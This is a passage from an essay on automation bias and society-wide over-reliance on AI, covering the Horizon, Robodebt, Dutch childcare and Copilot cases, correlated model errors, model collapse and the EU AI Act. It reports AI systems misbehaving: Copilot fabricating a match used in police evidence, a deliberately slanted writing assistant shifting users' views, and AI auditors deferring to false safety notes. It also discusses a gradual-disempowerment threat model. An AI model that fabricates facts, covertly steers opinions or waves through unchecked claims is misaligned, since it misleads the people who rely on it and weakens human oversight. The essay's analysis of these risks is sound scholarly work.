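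In July 2025, a public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams published the first volume of its report, which deals with the human impact and redress. Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had "disastrous impact on victims"* reports that Williams was satisfied that senior and less senior employees "knew or at the least should have known" that Horizon could make errors. Those who should have known may have trusted the system too much, but those who knew had stopped trusting it and still let the prosecutions rely on it. Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* gave September 2026 as the earliest date for the rest of the report, which the police are waiting for before they recommend any charges.

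### The presumption that computers work

English courts assume that a computer was working properly unless something suggests otherwise, which makes its output easier to accept. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that this presumption comes from the common law, which judges develop through their decisions. The defendant has to produce some evidence that the computer wasn't working, rather than the prosecution having to prove that it was.

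Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 used to require anyone who relied on computer evidence to show that the system was working properly. According to the Law Gazette, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, concluded that section 69 "serves no useful purpose", and its repeal took effect in 2000. The repeal left in place the presumption that computers work properly.

Green (2023), in *Computer says guilty*, argues that a presumption can cause miscarriages of justice if what it presumes is unrealistic or if the means of rebutting it are unrealistic. Both problems arise with large computer systems, because they always contain bugs and the evidence of those bugs is usually in logs that belong to the system's owner. A subpostmaster could point to a shortfall and say that it was wrong, but only Fujitsu and the Post Office could see whether other branches had the same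 problem. Under the presumption, a court must treat the absence of a known fault as a sign that nothing is wrong, which is also how an individual user's error of omission starts.

It is less certain that the presumption caused the Horizon convictions. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* reports no known case against a subpostmaster in which anyone quoted it. A default rule can still matter when nobody mentions it, since lawyers don't argue points they expect to lose. But there is much stronger evidence that the Post Office failed to disclose Horizon's faults, and a court that never hears about a bug could get the case wrong with or without the presumption.

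Several attempts to remove the presumption failed in 2026. In February, peers proposed restoring section 69. In March, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed a compromise under which courts could have admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. She withdrew the amendment on 10 March because the government preferred to change the rules of criminal procedure. In the same debate, Lord Arbuthnot cited a letter in which the minister wrote that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and that Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols before courts can rely on their output.

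Abolishing the presumption that a computer worked would have drawbacks, because so many prosecutions now include computer evidence. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record a discussion of the "potentially severe consequences" of having to establish this in every case. The committee approved a narrower draft, about hearsay and direct evidence from the same computer system, and sent it to ministers so that they could consult the peers. The committee's next set of changes, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, mostly took effect on 5 October and left the part of the rules on hearsay unchanged, and none of these steps removed the presumption.

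### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to 2019. It compared what people on benefits had declared each fortnight with their annual income from the tax office. If the figures didn't match, the system often divided the annual income evenly over the year and calculated a debt from the result. For example, a student might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for six months, then lose the job and correctly claim benefits for the other six. Averaging would give an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when the student earned nothing, so the student would appear to have been overpaid.

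Before Robodebt, staff who found a mismatch would often ask the employer for payslips. Under the new scheme, people on benefits had to prove the debt wrong themselves, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. The department's reviews rose from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week. In June 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, and had collected about A$751 million of it.

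Officials were warned before the scheme started that averaging didn't comply with the law. Lawyers in the social services department gave that advice in late 2014, according to the July 2023 report by Catherine Holmes, who led a royal commission into the scheme. The 2015 cabinet proposal still indicated that no change in the law was needed. In March 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled that averaged income didn't prove a debt. The department carried on without appealing the ruling. An appeal would have risked a binding judgment. Holmes also found that officials had set out to mislead the Ombudsman, who was investigating the scheme that year.

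Automation bias explains little of this. The scheme removed the person who would have checked, so hardly anyone at that stage could have shown the bias. The promised budget savings point to cost-cutting, the decision to proceed despite legal advice points to deliberate policy, and the treatment of the Ombudsman points to concealment. Some ministers and managers may have sincerely trusted the system, but the fault was in a rule that anyone could check by hand.

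The two inquiries into Robodebt also show that outsiders who see only the wrong debts need internal documents to tell whether the cause was a blunder or a deliberate choice. When Murphy approved a settlement in 2021, the evidence before the court didn't convince him that senior people had known the scheme was unlawful, and he recalled the maxim that a blunder is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy. Two years later, Holmes had the internal advice and emails and reached a much harsher conclusion.

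### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Between about 2005 and 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly demanded that parents repay childcare benefits, often tens of thousands of euros each. Early estimates put the number of parents at about 26,000, but the authorities have since recognised more than 30,000 as victims. In *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", December 2020), a parliamentary committee found that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. The government resigned a month later.

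From 2013 a model helped decide whom officials investigated. It scored applications by risk, and staff reviewed those with the highest scores. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of higher risk, and the reviewing official was told only that a family was high-risk, not why. On the narrow account, the official often had nothing to weigh against the score, so the fault lies with the authority for setting up the review that way.

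But people, not the model, decided what happened to the parents. The authority interpreted the law to mean that a parent who couldn't document part of their own contribution had to repay the whole year's benefit, and the country's highest administrative court accepted this reading until October 2019. In group investigations, officials also assumed that 80% of the parents involved were at fault. An advisory committee under the former minister Piet Hein Donner examined one of these investigations, into about 300 families, and called the authority's attitude "institutional bias", referring to how officials treated parents rather than how they treated software.

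In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, advised in a memo that it had acted wrongly towards these families and should compensate them. Managers didn't follow her advice, and the memo became public only in 2020. The National Ombudsman also criticised the families' treatment in August 2017. Amnesty says the authority had an incentive to recover as much money as possible, because this would show that its campaign against fraud paid for itself.

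The repayments were therefore harsh mainly because of deliberate policy, with some concealment afterwards. Automation bias may have made the first step worse, but nobody has measured by how much. Researchers could find out by comparing how officials treated high-scoring families with how they treated similar families whose files were selected at random. If officials were harsher on the high-scoring families when the files were equally good, the score itself was influencing them.

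### West Midlands Police and Copilot

A more recent case involves generative AI. In October 2025, Birmingham City Council barred supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa the following month. The home secretary told Parliament that the council followed the advice of a safety advisory group, which had acted on a recommendation by West Midlands Police (Mahmood, 2026, *2026 Statement on the Chair of West Midlands Police*). The police report to the group mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham United that had never taken place.

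West Midlands Police first told MPs that the mistake came from a Google search. Its chief constable, Craig Guildford, also repeatedly denied to Parliament that the force had used AI, according to Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error*. In January 2026 he corrected the claim about Google and apologised. Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot had invented the match, according to Radio Royal's *Police chief apologises for erroneous Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban evidence*.

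Anyone could have checked the fixture in a minute or two, so whoever put it in the report seems to have shown weak automation bias. A safety group and a council then let the claim through. By then it was in a police document, so its readers were relying on the police and may not have known that software was involved.

The official inspection suggests a further cause, confirmation bias, which is the tendency to read new information as support for what one already believes. The home secretary commissioned the inspection on 31 October 2025, and the chief inspector of constabulary, Sir Andy Cooke, sent his first findings on 14 January 2026. He concluded that "confirmation bias" had influenced how the force reached its recommendation (Jacques, 2026, *'Confirmation bias' influenced WMP's recommendation to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans*). If officers already wanted the ban, they had less reason to question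 a match that supported it. This would be selective adherence rather than general trust in Copilot, and the officers might have recommended the ban even without the invented match.

The force says its errors were unintentional, and Sky Sports' *Police chief apologises for erroneous Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban evidence* notes that Cooke's views may change as he gathers more information. The wrong answers to MPs could be concealment, or the senior officers may not have known how the claim got into their report. Records of who used Copilot and when the senior officers found out could settle that. To separate automation bias from confirmation bias, inspectors could look at which Copilot answers the officers checked. Officers who trusted the tool too much would have let through mistakes both for and against a ban, while officers who had already made up their minds would mostly have let through those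 that favoured one.

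## Can a whole society over-rely on automation?

The football match that Copilot invented was easy to disprove because fixture lists exist independently of Copilot. Societies correct many automated mistakes through similar independent checks: another employer interviews the rejected applicant, an old record contradicts a new one, or an expert objects in public. A whole society over-relies on automation when it depends on automated systems more than their accuracy justifies, and the people and records that would expose the mistakes have come to depend on the same systems.

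The claim that a whole society can over-rely on automation is stronger than the claim that many individuals can err at once. Unrelated mistakes in a thousand offices produce conflicting results, which show that something is wrong. But if all the offices make the same mistake, their results agree, and the agreement looks like confirmation. This can happen even if everyone involved is careful.

There are four ways it could come about, and the evidence for them differs in kind:

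| Route | What disappears | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correlated errors | A second opinion | Measured in tests of AI models and modelled for job markets |
| Feedback | Independent records | Measured in laboratories and modelled for policing |
| Shifts in opinion and knowledge | People who think and learn independently | Opinion shifts measured in experiments, loss of knowledge modelled |
| Dependence | A working alternative | Mostly argued |

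### The same mistake everywhere

Correlated errors are mistakes that many organisations make together because they use the same or similar systems. Suppose five employers each wrongly reject 10% of suitable applicants. If their errors are independent, a suitable applicant who applies to all five has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being rejected by every one. If all five use one system that always gives the same answer for a given applicant, the chance is 1 in 10. Each employer's error rate is still 10%, so an employer that audited only its own decisions would see no change.

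The total number of wrong rejections doesn't change either. The five employers make 50,000 of them for 100,000 suitable applicants. With independent errors, about 41,000 people are wrongly rejected at least once and only one is rejected by all five employers, whereas with the shared system all five reject the same 10,000 people.

This can happen even if the employers use different software. Suppose they use five systems, each with an error rate of 10%, and all five reject the 1% of suitable applicants whose CVs have an unusual layout. Even if the other errors are independent, about one suitable applicant in 100 is rejected by all five systems, a thousand times as many as if all the errors were independent.

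Researchers call the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers "algorithmic monoculture", after farms that plant a single crop and can lose all of it to one disease. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that monoculture can make decisions worse even when there is no shock comparable to a crop disease and the shared algorithm is more accurate than the judgment it replaces.

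Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, only one of whom is outstanding. Each firm's own recruiter ranks that candidate first 60% of the time, and an algorithm available to both firms does so 70% of the time. Otherwise, the outstanding candidate is equally likely to come second or third. The firms choose one after the other, in random order. With separate recruiters, one of the two firms hires the outstanding candidate 88% of the time. If both use the algorithm, this falls to 85%, because when the first firm chooses wrongly, the second is using the same ranking. Yet each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does. Switching alone raises a firm's chance of getting the outstanding candidate from 44% to 50.5%. Once both have switched, going back would lower it from 42.5% to 40.5%.

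The loss in this example is small, and it may be small in general. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), a mathematical study of a hiring market in which firms follow shared advice, sets an upper limit on the loss and finds no grave risk to overall welfare in that kind of market.

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures the effect on people by dividing the share who fail everywhere by the share expected if errors were independent. In the five-employer example, this ratio is 10,000. In the paper's experiments, training several systems on the same data reliably raised the ratio. Building systems on the same foundation model, a large model that developers adapt to many tasks, had mixed results that depended on the method of adaptation. A common supplier is therefore a reason to test for correlated errors, but doesn't prove that they exist.

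Commercial systems in use show the pattern too. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) draws on an audit of three systems each for images, speech and text. In every setting, all three systems failed on the same cases more often than independent errors would predict. Shared components may not be the cause, because some cases, such as a blurred photograph, are hard for any system, but the effect on the person concerned is the same either way.

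### Do different language models make different mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 language models. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, two models that both erred chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, which probably explains part of the agreement. But the more accurate two models were, the more their errors coincided, even if they came from different companies.

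Kim and colleagues then simulated 20 firms that used various language models to rank the same applicants, with each firm interviewing the top quarter of its ranking. If the rankings were unrelated, 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews, but about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so the 20% isn't an error rate.

Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, gave ten models from different providers pairs of invented applicants and asked which one to interview. They counted an applicant as shut out if at least nine of the ten models usually preferred the rival. If each model had chosen by coin toss, about 1% of applicants would have been shut out. The rate was 5.6% for base models, which have only learned to predict text, and 17.3% for versions that developers had trained further to follow instructions.

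Most of that increase came from better agreement about who suited the job, which is what employers want. But in eight of the ten models, the further training made older applicants less likely to get an interview. The finished models shut out 20.1% of older applicants and 14.5% of younger ones. Bone and colleagues contrast this with earlier research on American employers, in which racial discrimination varied widely from firm to firm, so an applicant who met prejudice at one firm could still succeed at another.

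Both experiments tested how models handle CVs or profiles and did not follow real hiring decisions. The second also used models small enough to run on a single processor.

### The objection from the number of jobs

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that the usual worry about exclusion doesn't account for the number of jobs. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people end up without a job whether the firms use one algorithm or 90. With a shared ranking, the candidate who comes second misses the first job and gets the next. The five-employer example works only because each employer applies a fixed standard, even if that leaves jobs unfilled.

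Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which employers fill every vacancy. When the employers all used the same model, successful applicants got jobs they ranked higher, because each had more offers to choose from. The employers did worse, because fewer of the best applicants got jobs.

But many decisions have no fixed number of places. A tax authority can accuse any number of families of fraud, and hospitals can miss any number of tumours. In these settings, an error against one person doesn't open a place for someone else, so correlated errors do increase the number of people whom every institution fails.

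Hedden and Raghavan also show that if we know nothing about the algorithms' biases, one algorithm is no more likely than many to exclude a whole social group. And a single ranking is easier to inspect for discrimination than the combined effect of 90 rankings. The results on older applicants weaken the first point, because they suggest that different models are often biased against the same groups. Employers who buy from ten different companies may still exclude the same group, and they lose the advantage of having only one system to inspect.

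### When a system's output becomes the evidence

An official who doubts an automated output usually checks it against the records, but this check is of little use if the system helped produce those records.

Suppose two districts have equal amounts of crime, but last year's records show 60 incidents in one and 40 in the other. Software sends the patrol to the district with more recorded crime, and the patrol records 50 more incidents there. The totals are now 110 and 40, so the patrol goes back. Even an officer who carefully checks the software against the records will conclude that it works. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign et al. (2017) proved that such a loop can occur in a mathematical model of predictive policing, whatever the true crime rates. Including crimes that residents report weakens the loop but doesn't remove it. Ensign et al. also found that the loop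 can be avoided by correcting the input data so that the system learns the true rates.

Feedback can also affect the systems themselves, as in model collapse, the decline of AI models that learn from the output of earlier models. *RAG Collapse* (2026) explains it with a die. If you roll a fair die ten times, there is about a 16% chance that you never roll a two. A new die made to match ten rolls without a two can't produce one, and neither can any die copied from it. AI models likewise lose rare cases first, and in medicine those are often the important ones.

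In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write chest X-ray reports, trained the next model on those reports, and continued for four generations. Every generation saw the same real X-rays. The share of reports that said there were no acute findings when a serious problem was present rose from 13.3% to 40.3%, and the models' vocabulary shrank from 8,186 words to 94.

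The paper's numbers warrant some caution. By the last generation, the models supposedly found a collapsed lung in 95% of images and also called 95% of images normal. The collapsed-lung count may have included reports that mentioned the condition only to rule it out. More importantly, He and colleagues gave the later models no human-written reports, and no hospital is known to do that. When they mixed real data back in, the damage was smaller. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) cites other studies that also found developers can reduce the problem by keeping real data in every round of training.

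There is no clear sign that model collapse has held back the leading models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that AI capabilities had continued to improve, especially in mathematics and coding. The greater danger is probably in specialised records, such as those of a hospital or a benefits agency, where nobody may keep track of which entries a person wrote. According to figures cited by He and colleagues, 31.5% of American hospitals had already brought generative AI into clinical work.

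People can also be part of the loop. In one experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw the answer of a biased AI. They changed their minds in about 33% of the cases where the AI disagreed with them and 0.3% of those where it agreed. Working with the AI also made their own judgments more biased. If developers train the next system on such judgments, it will learn the bias from people who seem to have formed it on their own.

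### Opinions and shared knowledge

Societies also find mistakes through public disagreement, which AI writing tools may reduce. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal. Some received suggestions from an AI that the researchers had told to favour one side. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, people with the biased AI ended up almost half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than people without it. This included participants who accepted none of its suggestions. About three-quarters of those with AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and a warning that the AI could make mistakes made little difference.

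Half a point could mean that half of the participants moved by one point, or that one in eight went from one end of the scale to the other. The researchers asked for people's views just after the task, so the shift may not last. Since there is no agreed right answer about the death penalty, these people didn't show automation bias. The result still matters because, if millions of people write with the same assistant, a slant in it could move them all in the same direction, and most of them would consider the assistant fair. This is an extrapolation, since the experiments measured the effect on individuals and not on a population.

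Writers use "knowledge collapse" in two senses. One, which *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) takes from Peterson, is a progressive narrowing of the information available to people. This could happen if everyone gets their information from a few AI models that give similar answers.

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, use "knowledge collapse" for something more drastic, the disappearance of a community's general knowledge. In their economic model, a good decision requires both general knowledge, such as how bonds work, and knowledge of one's own situation, such as when one will need the money. People who make the effort to learn acquire both, and some of the general knowledge passes to everyone else. AI that gives accurate personal advice makes that effort less worthwhile. Each person who stops learning is better off today but no longer adds to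 the general knowledge that other people and the AI rely on.

For example, a programmer might spend three hours on an obscure fault and post the solution online, where it saves 20 other people an hour each. With AI, the programmer fixes the fault in five minutes and posts nothing. If the AI can help the other 20 as well, nobody loses. But if the AI could fix the fault only because earlier programmers had posted similar solutions, it will be less useful for the next new fault.

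In the model, general knowledge eventually vanishes if the AI's advice is accurate enough and people cut their effort sharply in response. More accurate advice makes people better off up to a point, beyond which it makes them worse off in the long run. Better ways of pooling what people learn always help. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence of falling activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, and a similar pattern on Wikipedia for topics that ChatGPT covers well. This supports the first step of the argument, that people make less effort when AI can help them, but it doesn't show that knowledge has been lost, since many of the missing questions may already have had good answers.

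*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) makes two criticisms of Acemoglu and colleagues' model. Nobody has measured how much people reduce their effort, although the result depends on it. The model also assumes that AI can't create general knowledge, which is increasingly hard to believe. Acemoglu and colleagues partly anticipate the second criticism. If AI produces some knowledge by itself, general knowledge no longer falls to zero in their model, though it can still decline.

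Other models suggest that the outcome depends on how people use AI. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes work by Collins and colleagues on Rogers' paradox, in which a population that adds copying may end up no better off, because copying saves effort but works only while someone else is still learning about a changing world. Collins and colleagues found that the paradox also holds for people who copy an AI, but disappears if people go back and learn for themselves when a copied answer fails. In another model, from *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), several AI systems that each learn from local or specialised data improve what people know, and replacing them with one global system makes it worse in at least one respect.

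### When there is no alternative left

Dependence on a technology becomes over-reliance when a society can no longer respond to evidence that the technology is faulty. Dependence is not a mistake in itself, since cities are right to depend on electricity.

Suppose a faulty benefits system does €10 million of damage a year. While trained staff and their procedures still exist, going back to them costs €30 million, which is less than the €50 million of damage the system would do over five more years. Once the staff have left, and the law, the forms and other agencies' software are all built around the automated system, replacing it costs €100 million. Keeping it for another five years is then cheaper, even though everyone knows it is faulty. Loss of skill can trap a single organisation in the same way, but the problem is worse for a whole society because there may be no other organisation to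 hire experienced people from. Acemoglu and colleagues' paper on knowledge collapse mentions a related model by Ide, in which firms automate entry-level tasks and beginners no longer learn from experts.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) take this argument to its extreme in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. As AI becomes a cheaper substitute for people, competition pushes each institution to replace them, and they lose this leverage. The losses reinforce one another, since companies that no longer need workers can lobby for laws that favour automation, and a government that taxes those companies has less reason to listen to voters. People could permanently lose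 control over their future without any AI system trying to seize it.

The comparison with oil states gives this some support, because governments funded by oil revenue can often ignore their citizens. But Norway is rich in oil and remains a democracy, which suggests that strong institutions can survive if they are in place before the oil revenue arrives. Legal rights don't depend entirely on economic usefulness either. Pensioners have considerable political power, though most no longer work. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners are protected by workers who expect to become pensioners, and that a fully automated economy would have no such workers.

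Another objection is that AI systems that faithfully serve their users could warn them about the trend and help them organise against it. That would help only if people could agree to slow down, since a firm or country that slowed down alone might lose to its competitors. The proposed mechanism is plausible, but nobody has measured how much influence people have already lost, if any, or shown at what point the process would become irreversible. The problem is also wider than automation bias, because people could see what was happening and still be unable to stop it, like the people in Strauß's self-reinforcing circle, who keep using a system they know to be faulty.

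### Can AI systems check one another?

If people can't check everything, they could have a second AI check the first, but this fails if the second AI makes the same errors or defers to the first.

Kim and colleagues found that language models used as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves. A judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given the same wrong answer. If a checker normally catches 80% of mistakes, but can't detect half of them because it makes them too, it will catch only 40%.

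Deference is a separate problem. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked language models to look for security flaws in computer code, with notes from an automated analysis tool. Some notes listed a missing safety check as present (a false assurance), and others listed an existing check as missing (a false alarm). The study covered eleven model configurations and 16,572 audits.

False assurances that code was safe lowered the models' detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points, while false alarms never significantly reduced their accuracy. After a false note about a missing safety check, the models tended to look for the check and find it. But they often accepted a false note that the code was safe, even though the code in front of them contained the evidence against it. This resembles an error of omission by a person who stops looking because a system has reported no problem.

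Telling the models to be careful didn't reliably help. One model's accuracy when given false assurances rose by 12 points after it verified each note in a separate step and was shown which ones had failed. A second model gained about half as much, which could have been due to chance. The study covered only isolated pieces of C and C++ code, but it shows that replacing a human checker with an AI doesn't automatically remove automation bias.

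### What could limit the risk?

Competition should help, because it gives buyers different systems to choose from and lets them leave a supplier whose system makes too many mistakes. In Kim and colleagues' simulation, 20 firms using the same model would all interview the same 25% of applicants, leaving the other 75% with no interviews. When the firms used a variety of models, about 20% got no interviews, still some 60 times the rate expected if the firms' rankings were unrelated. Competition helps less if all buyers choose the most accurate models, because those models make the most similar errors. And the customer is usually the employer or agency, so a person who is wrongly rejected can't switch suppliers.

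Public distrust is a weaker protection against over-reliance than it seems. People can ignore a chatbot they distrust, but benefit claimants can't refuse to be scored by an automated system. In the writing experiments, even people who rejected every AI suggestion shifted their views. Distrust helps most when it leads voters or courts to demand evidence that a system works.

Low adoption is a better reason to doubt the largest claims. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week, including over half the population in some countries. In much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, the share was probably below 10%. But AI can affect people who don't use it. Bone and colleagues cite British surveys in which 62% of companies used AI for hiring.

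In the five-employer example, if three employers share a system and the other two decide independently, all five reject a suitable applicant in one case in 1,000. That is 100 times as often as if all five decided independently, but a hundredth as often as if they all shared the system. A few institutions that work differently can therefore protect many people.

The strongest counterargument is that a shared system can be more accurate, but even then it can increase the number of people rejected by every employer. Suppose the five employers, who each independently reject 10% of suitable applicants, switch to a shared system that rejects only 1%. The number of wrong rejections falls by 90%, and the share of suitable applicants rejected at least once falls from 41% to 1%. But the share rejected by all five rises from one in 100,000 to one in 100, so a suitable applicant who needs only one of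 the jobs would be safer with the less accurate employers.

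## Does requiring human oversight solve the problem?

Requiring a person to oversee an automated system does not, by itself, prevent over-reliance. The person may accept the system's mistakes, and having a reviewer can exempt a faulty system from stricter rules. European law now includes a rule that overseers should be aware of automation bias, but the rule doesn't apply yet, and awareness does little to prevent the bias.

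### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, puts many of its duties on "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. It distinguishes the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, which uses it. Under Article 14, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. In the current text, the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must enable overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

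- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it
- "remain aware" of the tendency to rely or over-rely on its output, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

A stricter rule covers systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it. Separate checks matter because Skitka's two-person crews missed as many events as people working alone. However, police, border and asylum authorities are exempt where the rule is disproportionate under EU or national law.

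None of these duties apply yet, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to the National Law Review, the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring or credit software, will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The duties for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The amendment did not change the wording of Article 14.

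### Why awareness is a weak duty

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 is the first EU rule to name a cognitive bias. They found little in the Act's history to explain why it names only automation bias. The European Parliament had cited experiments on over-reliance and warned that a human check isn't feasible in all cases, but the final Act doesn't repeat that warning.

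Laux and Ruschemeier's main concern is that providers will treat the duty as a duty to inform, and add a paragraph about automation bias to the manual. In the prescribing experiment described earlier, false alerts misled students in most cases despite an instruction to double-check. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore argue for a stricter reading, under which a warning that has no effect on overseers doesn't comply with Article 14, because the article requires oversight to be effective.

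The wording also leaves out measures that reduce over-reliance without making anyone more aware of it. For example, halving a caseworker's caseload may do more good than a training course on bias, but it does not clearly count as enabling them to "remain aware" of their tendency to over-rely on the system.

A provider worried about fines might also design its system to express doubt about every output, so that overseers reject more of them, including correct ones. The deployer and the people affected would suffer the consequences of those mistakes. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act may reflect a choice to tolerate human error as long as it doesn't shift power to machines. That choice is harder to defend when the system is much more accurate than its overseers.

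### Who is responsible?

The provider controls the screen and the instructions, while the deployer controls the caseload, the staffing and most of the training. All of these can affect automation bias, but Article 14 makes only the provider responsible for awareness of it. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but doesn't mention automation bias.

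Suppose a benefits agency buys software that carries a prominent warning about over-reliance. The agency trains its caseworkers and gives them the authority to overrule the software, then sets a target of 70 cases a day, which in the earlier example left no time to check anything. The software provider can say that it doesn't set targets, and the agency that its staff are trained and free to disagree.

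Laux and Ruschemeier would close this gap by reading the two articles together, so that deployers must also address the causes of automation bias they control. This reading is sensible, because "necessary support" could easily include enough time. But the text doesn't say so, and courts can't settle the question until the duties apply.

Some systems can avoid Article 14. Under Article 6(3), a provider may decide that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk, for instance because it isn't meant to replace or influence an earlier human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people can over-rely on a system whatever its maker intended, and that no authority reviews the provider's decision before the system goes on sale. They propose requiring providers to consider automation bias before claiming the exception. However, the Act always treats a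 listed system as high-risk if it profiles people, which should rule out the exception for most software that scores benefit claimants or job applicants.

### Why bias is hard to prove in a single case

An official who accepts a wrong recommendation may have trusted the system too much, or might have made the same mistake without it. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a single decision will rarely prove automation bias. Repeating the decision process as an experiment would usually cost too much, so they expect courts to rely on experts who review the working conditions and records such as time stamps. If an official approved a long file in 20 seconds, the time stamp would show that the official hadn't read it all, but not that reading it would have changed the decision.

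Data on similar decisions can help a court judge whether wrong advice caused a particular mistake. In the prescribing experiment, students withheld a safe medicine in 64% of cases with a false alert and 7% of cases without alerts. If false alerts never prevented a mistake, they caused 89% of the mistakes that followed them (57 of every 64). A court could reasonably conclude that the alert probably caused any particular one of those mistakes. But if wrong advice raises an office's error rate only from 25% to 30%, it causes just one in six of the errors that follow it. The claimant would need figures for that office or a very similar one, which usually only the agency could collect.

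It may also be unclear which decision was right. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose provider promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the highest group's rate. If the system selects three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is only 75% of the men's. An overseer who accepts this result may have missed discrimination or may have judged the process fair. It is impossible to tell which from these numbers alone, because a random draw of seven names from these 20 people would give women three places or fewer half the time.

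Regulators face a similar problem when they inspect a system before anything has gone wrong. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests can't easily assess whether oversight is effective. An inspector can press a stop button to check that it works, but it is harder to tell whether an overseer would notice the need to press it. That depends on the person, the workload and how long the system has gone without a visible failure. Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards that will accompany the Act to refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI. They describe testing each oversight arrangement as a possible "gold standard", but doubt that European lawmakers will require it because it would be so expensive.

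### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already protects people from decisions that rest "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

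The word "solely" suggests that having an employee approve every output would be an easy way around the rule. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) made this harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked to see her data. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but kept the details secret and pointed out that its customers made the actual decisions.

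The court ruled that calculating such a score is itself an automated decision if lenders draw "strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The judges were also concerned that OQ might otherwise get no explanation, because SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain a score that didn't count as a decision, and the bank generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

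According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a website on constitutional law, the ruling depended on the finding about how banks behave. The ruling matters for automation bias because an employee's formal power to disagree may not be enough if they almost never use it. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation could meet the AI Act's oversight duties, with overseers who are fully aware of automation bias, and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR.

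But a bank can follow a score in almost all cases without over-relying on it. Suppose it refuses 95 of 100 applicants with low scores. If its loan officers would have refused 90 of them without seeing the score, the score may have changed only five decisions. If they would have refused 40, it changed at least 55. The court didn't need to distinguish these situations, since Article 22 protects people from automated decisions whether or not the decisions are accurate.

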